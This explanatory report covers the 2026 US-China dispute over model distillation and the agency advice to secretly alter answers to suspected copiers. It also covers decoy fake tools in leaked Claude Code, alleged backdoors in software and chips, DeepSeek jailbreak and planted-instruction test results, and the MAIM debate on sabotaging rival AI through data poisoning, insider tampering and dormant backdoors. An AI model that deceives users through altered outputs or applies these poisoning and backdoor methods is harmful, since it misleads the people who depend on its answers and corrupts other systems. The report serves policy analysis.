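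There is evidence that state-linked groups want to influence AI systems and that their text reaches chatbots and sometimes training data. The record also suggests that an insider can disrupt training. There is no public evidence that any government has delayed a rival's AI programme or planted a usable backdoor, though a backdoor that had never been triggered would probably leave none.

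## The 2026 dispute over distillation, altered answers and alleged backdoors

In September 2026 three American security agencies advised US developers to alter the answers their models give to suspected Chinese copiers. The purpose is to make a rival's training data less useful, though the agencies presented the advice as a way for companies to protect their own services. Of the measures governments have openly recommended, this is probably the closest to data poisoning. Two months earlier a Chinese government body had warned of a "backdoor" in an American coding tool, but that accusation concerned ordinary software, not hidden behaviour in a model.

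### How copying creates dependence

A company that trains its model on a rival's answers avoids the work of producing good examples, but it lets the rival write part of its training data. If the rival recognises the copier, it can decide what the copier's model will learn.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic said that 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Lawfare reports. It blamed three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Just Security. It later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. Alibaba denied this.

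Sixteen million exchanges would be a tiny part of a pretraining dataset, but post-training uses far less data. DeepSeek's published account of R1 describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of sixteen million. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how many of Claude's answers they trained on, but distilled answers could make up a large share of the post-training data. The share was what mattered in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments on a variant of subliminal learning.

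Copiers particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal experiment with several training runs that started from the same student model. In some runs, the student learned from what users normally see, which is the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and a record of the tools used. In others, it also had the teacher model's exact reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a critical blog post on OpenAI's findings, reports that the students with the exact reasoning did better (O'Shei, 2026).

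### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that he accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He promised that the government would share intelligence about these campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

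Kratsios also wrote that, as those defences improved, foreign developers who built on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models. He may only have meant that copiers would lose access to the American models they relied on, or he may have been hinting that they could no longer trust those models' answers. Either reading gives a Chinese developer a reason to check distilled data more carefully, which takes time even if nobody has tampered with it.

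Lawfare's writers doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department followed the memo with a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The dispute intensified after 16 July, when Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that Kratsios accused the company of trying to steal proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model. American officials threatened sanctions.

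### What the September advisory recommends

The most detailed official account of the American accusations is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

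They recommend three immediate actions. Developers should look for suspicious accounts and prompts, such as new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, and share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers. Developers should also "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises how the agencies expect developers to alter responses. The table compares the measures listed in the article with two stronger ones that the article does not list.

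| What the developer does | What the suspected copier receives | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Varies the style, or the route to the answer | Correct answers that are harder to learn from | Yes |
| Limits the depth of reasoning | Answers with less of the method behind them | Yes |
| Switches the account to a weaker model | Honest answers, but more mistakes | Yes |
| Adds controlled noise to the output | Answers that may be less accurate | Yes |
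| Writes false answers on purpose | Errors to learn from | No |
| Plants a trigger and a response | Material for a backdoor | No |

The agencies say a developer can switch a suspected copier to a weaker model without notice. In confirmed cases, the developer can also alter responses without telling the operator, which is a broader permission than the specific measures in the table. But it should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, since they might otherwise publish test results for a model that ordinary customers never see.

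The agencies' evidence against the companies is uneven. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. They say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity. Some of their dates also conflict. They say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 was first released in January 2025, before either of them. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those versions, but then the period they give is wrong.

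### The Chinese replies

China's Commerce Ministry had already responded to the threat of sanctions over Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the statement the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after their American rivals for distillation to explain their quality.

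The timing is some evidence against the claim that Moonshot built all of Kimi K3 by copying. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a frontier model on Fable's answers in that time, but it might have used them in post-training. The American agencies also say that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a short interval does not rule out copying.

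The ministry replied to the advisory itself on 9 September. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, it called distillation a neutral and common technique and accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect private companies from competition. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also repeated that China was willing to hold talks on AI.

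The charge of double standards has some basis. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, as Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But Kimi is openly available, while the American agencies accuse the Chinese companies of using false accounts and resellers to get round restrictions.

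Neither ministry statement includes an objection to the advice on altering answers, although the reporter's question in September mentioned the recommended defences. A complaint would have been awkward, because by protesting about tampered answers Beijing would have more or less admitted that Chinese companies train on them. Without one, American developers have no clear idea how Beijing would respond if a Chinese company found that someone had deliberately corrupted its data.

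### Defence of a service or poisoning of a model

The main reason to regard altered answers as defence is that a developer owes nothing to someone who copies its model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and anyone who uses a false account to reach it breaks the company's terms. It seems odd to say that Anthropic may refuse to answer such a customer but may not give a weaker answer. Anthropic also doesn't have to break into anyone's computers, because the copier collects the answers and chooses to train on them.

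That last point is weaker than it looks, since someone who posts poisoned documents on a website does not break into anything either. The two cases differ in permission. A developer that gathers public web pages may be entitled to read them, whereas a distiller with false accounts has taken answers the provider tried to withhold.

The strongest reason to call altered answers poisoning is that they have to be secret. A copier whose request is refused knows immediately and can look elsewhere, but one that is silently given weaker answers may spend weeks of computing time on them before it notices. SecureWorld explains that the agencies favour secrecy because a copier who knew about the change could avoid it. A defender has good reason to want secrecy, but it means the measure works by deceiving a rival about its training data, much as fast16 deceived engineers about their simulations.

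One way to separate defence from sabotage is to ask whether the copier ends up with a worse model than if it had never copied. Correct answers with little reasoning would usually still teach the copier's model something, so they only reduce the benefit of copying. False answers could make the model worse, and a planted trigger would put everyone who used it at risk. Answers from a weaker model fall between these cases, because they could harm the copier's model if it was already the better of the two. By this standard, most of the measures in the advisory are defensive, though a developer could follow its general advice to alter responses in ways that are not.

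This standard leaves out harm to bystanders. The agencies tell developers to watch for accounts that run day and night without human pauses and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. A small company that runs automated agents could show the same patterns. It would pay for the best model and receive something worse, with no reason to suspect it. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether its answers have been downgraded.

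Altered answers might also reach people not involved in the training. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that someone sent Claude queries meant for Moonshot's Kimi models. A person who asked Kimi a question could then have received whatever Anthropic sent to the suspected distiller. One such query was linked to the Chinese military, so a deliberately false answer could have had consequences well beyond model quality.

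Government involvement adds to the risk. The advisory is not an order, and private companies would alter the answers. But the NSA, an intelligence agency, co-wrote it, so officials in Beijing could blame the US government for any fault that a Chinese developer found in its distilled data, including a model's ordinary mistakes.

### Decoys in the leaked code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Programmers who read it reported that the agent could add descriptions of fake tools to a session in order to mislead distillers. A company that trained its own model on recordings of such sessions might teach it to call tools that do not exist.

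This would be closer to poisoning than anything in the table's upper rows, because a fake tool's only use is to mislead whoever copies it. But the feature's presence does not prove that Anthropic turned it on against real users, or that any rival's model learned from the decoys. Techzine reports separately that Claude's Fable 5 hides its reasoning from suspected distillers and is deliberately unhelpful to them. If so, Anthropic was already doing something similar to what the agencies recommended.

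### How copiers could avoid altered answers

Distillers can protect themselves in several ways. The agencies describe Chinese companies that spread requests over several providers, switch automatically when one route fails and test the quality of the output to detect countermeasures. They list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that Moonshot copied. A company with four suppliers can compare their answers to the same question, and if one alters its output, the other three still provide good data.

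Tom's Hardware describes another route, in which foreign developers buy records of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The American developer has no reason to suspect these customers when its model answers them, so it cannot alter their answers without also altering those that ordinary customers get.

*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise its cost or lower the quality of the results. It suggests that broader policies might be necessary. This is discouraging for a state that wants to delay a rival, because a rival that suspects the answers have been altered can stop using them and still has its own researchers, chips and data.

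Corrupted output could also come back to the United States. The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, and Thinking Machines reportedly used the later Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. If OpenAI had planted a hidden fault in GPT-4o's answers, the fault might conceivably have reached an American competitor through Moonshot, although nobody has shown that a fault would survive so many steps. The more immediate risk is to American companies that use Chinese models directly. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off their access to such models.

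### Withholding answers instead

By the end of 2026, the leading American developers were publicising defences that mainly block copiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, claims that new measures cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Tribune, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage filter to stop attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders. OpenAI reports that its simulated attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

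Both results come from the companies' own evaluations. Anthropic also admits it doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new methods, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. But if the results hold, they weaken the case for altering answers, because a developer that can keep its most valuable data away from copiers has less need to corrupt it.

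Blocking is also more open than altering, because customers know that something has gone wrong and can complain, but it still affects innocent customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts its rate of false alarms at under 0.1 per cent. If the true rate is just below that, one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and the filter catches every one, about half of the blocked requests would still be innocent. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones.

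O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for it and that it often contains the first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following orders. Hiding it to prevent copying could therefore make it harder for users to notice a fault in the model, including a planted one.

### The alleged backdoor in Claude Code

The Chinese accusation began with a user's Reddit post at the end of June 2026, which claimed that Claude Code contained hidden code to identify people using it from China. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, replied on 30 June that the code was an experiment from March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the company had since developed better safeguards and had been meaning to remove the code. Anthropic removed it on 1 July, according to Exame's *China alerta para risco de segurança no Claude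 Code, da Anthropic* (2026).

On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology operates, warned of a "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Anthropic's AI coding tool. It said the tool could send a user's region and identity to remote servers without consent, as Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports. It advised users to uninstall these versions or update to one without the code. The advice to update suggests that the objection was to this mechanism rather than to Anthropic's software as a whole.

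The alleged backdoor was in the program that connects a user's computer to the model, not in the model itself, and nobody accused Anthropic of changing the code that Claude wrote for Chinese users. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) reports that the mechanism checked time zones, proxy addresses and identifiers linked to Chinese companies and AI laboratories. Security specialists usually use "backdoor" to mean something that lets someone control a computer remotely or steal source code, and no public independent audit had shown that the mechanism allowed either.

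The complaint still had some merit. Claude Code needs broad access to a user's files, and Anthropic had not disclosed the checks. A tool that can detect a Chinese laboratory could also help a developer decide whose answers to alter, although there is no public evidence that Anthropic used the checks for this.

Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July and told them to use its own coding tool, Qoder. Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that Alibaba announced the ban before the official warning, and that Anthropic had already said Alibaba was not eligible to use Claude. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the code was, especially since Alibaba stood to gain from promoting Qoder and was in a public dispute with Anthropic over distillation.

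Outsiders found this mechanism because they could read the program, and Anthropic acknowledged it almost at once. A similar accusation about a model's weights would be much harder to settle.

### Nvidia's chips and American reviews of Chinese models

China had made a comparable accusation about hardware a year earlier. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had said Nvidia had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It also referred to calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips.

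Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that these would give hackers weaknesses to exploit. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Its suspicion was understandable, because American lawmakers were proposing location checks on chips to catch smugglers. But a location check would tell an export-control agency where a chip is, whereas an off switch controlled by the chip's maker would let an adversary halt a training run.

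American officials have raised similar questions about Chinese models. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for foreign AI systems to be assessed, including for possible backdoors. That September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a review of three DeepSeek models. In one test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly harmful requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

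These are serious weaknesses, but the reviewers did not report a planted backdoor. Poor safety training would produce the same results, and a backdoor would probably not show up in tests of this kind. The reviewers also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models, which may again be an effect of censorship. A later American review, which Anthropic cites, rated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable openly available model so far, but did not check whether anyone had tampered with it.

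### From October to December 2026

In October the United States went beyond accusations and imposed sanctions, but over a conventional theft. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions against Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm, and three affiliates for allegedly financing the start-up. MiraclePlus denied investing in it. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of files, which is much easier to prove than that a model was trained on another model's answers.

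Washington also tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign datacentres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. A government that wants to slow Chinese AI can see whether a company has lost access to a datacentre, which gives chip restrictions an advantage over altered answers. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry protested the computing rules and what it called baseless sanctions on AI start-ups, Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports.

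The dispute coincided with unusually frequent diplomacy. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen in mid-November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. But their trade truce was due to expire in January, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The American advice to alter answers and China's threat of countermeasures also remained in place.

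## The strategic case for sabotage and its critics

A state might sabotage a rival's AI programme to delay it, to deter the rival from a bid for dominance, or to compel the rival to accept limits. Poisoned data suits delay best, because it works only while the victim is unaware of it. Deterrence and compellence depend on threats, which have no effect on a rival that doesn't know about them. The best-known case for sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is a theory of deterrence. Its critics doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough, or a rival's progress visible enough, for deterrence to work.

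### What each aim requires

| Aim | What the rival has to believe | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nothing in particular, and ignorance helps | The rival's model arrives later or is weaker |
| Deterrence | That a bid for dominance would fail or cost too much | The rival never makes the bid |
| Compellence | That the damage will continue until it gives way, and will then stop | The rival halts its project or accepts inspections |

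If American agents spoil a Chinese model's training and delay its release from March to July, they have succeeded whether or not Beijing ever learns the cause. But the delay helps only if the United States uses those four months, for example to finish its own model, improve its defences or negotiate. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the rival has to back down from something it has already begun.

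Sabotage also has to be weighed against other responses. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, described a "rival AI deployment problem", in which a state has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can acquiesce, as the United States did when the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons. It can seek an agreement on when and how the rival will use the system. Or it can threaten coercion through sanctions, clandestine operations or military strikes.

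Belfield classed the poisoning of training data as a clandestine operation and expected such sabotage to delay a determined rival but not stop it. He thought an agreement might be the least bad option, though each side would need assurance that the other was complying. For simplicity, he assumed that the state knew how far its rival had got. Much of the argument over MAIM concerns what happens when a state lacks that knowledge.

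### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed MAIM in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that sells labelled training data. Their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could give one state a "strategic monopoly". It might locate a rival's nuclear submarines, for example, or build a missile defence that no rival could penetrate.
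2. A state could get there through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a small lead could soon become a large one.
3. Rivals would be in danger whether the leading state kept control of its system or lost it.
4. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, which would be fairly easy. Burying a datacentre can take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.
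5. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the attempt, so the powers would reach a standoff without needing a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the attacks as a ladder, which a state would climb only as far as it had to.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with weights or training data, making chips fail more often |
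| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a datacentre's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a datacentre or its power plant |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many datacentres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They also class the theft of model weights as covert sabotage rather than espionage, presumably because a stolen copy narrows the gap between the two states. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

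To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments agree on an escalation ladder, build datacentres away from cities, and separate ordinary AI services from projects that threaten other states. It also advises against fortifying datacentres, because the threat of sabotage works only if each side remains vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.

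Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks, including data poisoning, so that they do not have to resort to missiles. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which would help hide an attack and limit the diplomatic damage. But they also write that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge". It is hard to see how one operation could both stay hidden and make that readiness known.

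### The conflict between secrecy and coercion

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who developed much of the modern theory of coercion, distinguished it from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what the victim decides. Coercion works by getting the victim to choose to give way to avoid harm it expects. For this to work, the victim must understand what the coercer wants and believe that it will be harmed if it refuses and spared if it complies.

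To convince a rival that it could ruin a training run, a state would have to show how. The rival could then filter out any poisoned documents, dismiss any insider involved or restore an earlier copy of the model. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, made the same point in Lawfare about hacking in general, noting that a victim who discovers an operation can change the passwords, repair the weakness and remove the malware. Poisoned data, unlike missiles, becomes less dangerous when a state reveals it.

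If the state keeps the poisoning secret, the rival may end up with a worse model, but it will probably blame its own engineers, as the managers at Natanz did. It would lose time without learning that anyone wanted it to stop.

Poison also has to be in place before the rival has done anything wrong, whereas a threat normally takes effect only if the rival does what it was warned not to do. A dormant backdoor is closer to a threat, since the state can leave it unused as long as the rival complies. But the state cannot prove that the backdoor exists without helping the rival find it.

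If the rival complies and the saboteur promises that no poison remains, the rival cannot verify the promise, because no existing test can show that a model is free of backdoors. The rival might feel obliged to retrain the model anyway, in which case it has gained little by complying.

A state could try to avoid the dilemma by revealing one operation and keeping its other methods secret. The Cato Institute argues that American cyberattacks on North Korea's missile programme demonstrated what the United States could do, even though they failed to halt the programme. However, North Korea may not have known which of its failures were caused by sabotage. The victim also learns what to protect from a revealed operation, as may have happened after Stuxnet.

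Another option is to announce a danger without giving details. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could deter thieves by declaring that they have put backdoors in their own models. This might work even as a bluff, because a thief could not easily disprove it. A similar announcement about a rival's own model would work less well, because the rival has the training records and can investigate. The rival might have to run a round of checks, but the state that made the announcement would get the blame for every disappointing training run afterwards.

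MAIM's supporters reply that the saboteur does not have to be known. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever is responsible, much as a builder may avoid a flood plain because of the risk of floods. This is a fair answer for deterrence, provided that sabotage succeeds often enough to put states off. It does not help with compellence, because a state that wants to stop the damage has to know whose demands to meet.

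Hendrycks and Khoja also describe MAIM as pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That brings it closer to what Schelling called brute force, because the sabotage itself would have to stop the project, and any fear it caused would be an added benefit.

### Whether the prospect of failure would deter anyone

Coercion theory distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. David Abecassis uses this distinction in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Spoiling a training run is denial, which tends to be less provocative than punishment. But Abecassis argues that denial may be too weak to deter a state unless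 it makes failure almost certain. A state seeking world dominance might not give up merely because sabotage would delay it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project and hope the sabotage fails, because halting would mean losing the project anyway. This goes slightly too far, since a state that continues also risks the billions it has yet to spend. Abecassis acknowledges that cautious leaders might be unwilling to spend so much on a project that would probably fail.

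Nuclear deterrence avoids the problem because it rests on punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula for how much victory must be worth before a nuclear first strike makes sense:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's initial cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, victory has to be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success. If the chance is one in 100, victory has to be worth more than 10,000, so a strike makes sense only if victory is extremely valuable to the attacker.

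In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. The leader therefore has no punishment to fear, and its rivals have to stop it before it wins. This supports basing MAIM on pre-emption, but it assumes that the winner takes everything. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) question that assumption in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think other states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back, or steal the winning model.

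### Progress that is hard to see

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and order sabotage. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made better use of them. DeepSeek's R1, which cost much less to develop than American frontier models, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

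The spread of AI development across many companies and the possibility of a sudden breakthrough add to the difficulty. A state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to make its progress look slower than it was.

Sabotage makes the balance of power even harder to judge, because even the victim of a successful poisoning would misjudge its own strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

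Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but argue that this would be true in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to help by persuading governments to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this reasoning circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but under MAIM it needs the threat to obtain inspections.

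Spying might provide enough information at first, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest when they say that deterrence can start with each state's own capabilities. This is plausible for a datacentre that satellites can photograph, but less so for an advance in software, unless the state already has someone inside the company.

### Red lines that a rival can cross gradually

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, an act that would justify sabotage. They describe it as a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. Critics reply that no single step would clearly cross this line. AI systems might do a fifth of a company's research one year and half the next, and a government would struggle to say which increase justified sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney compare this gradual change to slicing a salami, and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which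 no one could mistake for normal activity.

Abecassis adds that it might be too late to act once a recursion begins, since a state could soon turn its results into a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere.

They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Vague threats are therefore compatible with restraint, but the restraint may have other causes.

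If everything else fails, they write, early acts of sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An obvious cyberattack on a datacentre might do this. Data poisoning is the cheapest and least provocative form of sabotage, but it is also the least useful as a warning, because the rival won't recognise it as sabotage as long as it looks like an ordinary training failure.

### Surviving copies and stronger defences

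A sabotaged rival may recover quickly. Abecassis points out that it can return to the last good copy of its model. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could also rebuild a damaged datacentre or move training elsewhere.

Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which players representing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both sides but did not halt either, and he had not seen even physical strikes stop AI development in any exercise. He calls the exercises a limited sample, and they are weak evidence because the players do not know what real sabotage could achieve.

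Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that carried on would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. It would also reveal its intentions by fortifying its projects. These are reasonable benefits, but they would slow the race, whereas the original proposal offered the prospect of a standoff.

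Better protection would also take away the milder forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, favours deterrence over a race but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

American security experts are trying to improve such protection. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. Their top ten priorities include a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI, with responses such as economic sanctions. Gekker and colleagues believe that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it publicly. If the strategy worked, it would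 undermine MAIM, which requires American projects to remain vulnerable to Chinese sabotage.

### The Threat of Sabotage scenario

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) call a standoff like MAIM "Threat of Sabotage" and are unsure how likely or stable it would be. It mainly requires that states can detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a rival would need to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one.

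If, hypothetically, breakout takes six months and spies need four to notice it, sabotage has two months to work. Poisoned web pages would almost certainly be too slow, but an insider already in place might act in time.

Governments could allow more time by dismantling datacentres or deleting their most capable models. They could also let each other watch, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting reconnaissance flights. Their security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to get in. Barnett and Scher also worry that sabotage might not be repeatable, because each side would learn from earlier attacks and strengthen its defences until no usable methods were left.

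They compare the scenario with three others. In "Off Switch and Halt", states build the means to stop dangerous AI development together and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races for control of the technology. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue much as they do now. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
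|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by researchers who openly favour the first scenario. The researchers give Threat of Sabotage some credit for slowing AI down with little cooperation. But it becomes more stable as governments add inspections and reduce their computing power, and by then it closely resembles the negotiated Off Switch.

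Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion and suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. Governments could monitor that line more easily. Poisoned data would do little to enforce it, because the violation would happen before any training began.

### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes a more general weakness of covert operations, which is that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Speed is how quickly an operation produces results. Intensity is how severe its effects are and how many targets they reach. Control is the attacker's command of the compromised system and of what happens through it. Maschmeyer defines subversion as the secret exploitation of any system to harm an adversary, so his theory also covers degradation.

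The trade-off arises because the attacker has to work secretly through someone else's system. Learning the system takes time, and an attacker who hurries is more likely to make mistakes. Larger effects are more likely to attract attention. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, where he expected these constraints to matter least because Russia was much stronger and had years to practise. He concluded that they still limited what the operations achieved.

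Data poisoning fits the theory well:

| Method | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | Slow, because the rival decides when to collect data and train | Potentially wide, if the model has many users | Poor, because the poison may not survive filtering |
| Insider tampering with training | Slow to arrange, quick once someone is in place | Potentially severe, but a large effect is easier to notice | Better, while the insider keeps access |
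| Dormant backdoor | Slow to plant, quick to use | Limited by where the trigger appears | Good only if the backdoor survives later training |

In a Lawfare reply to a critic, Maschmeyer added that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. If so, sabotage would be least dependable in the emergency envisaged under MAIM, when a rival is months from superintelligence and the state must act at once.

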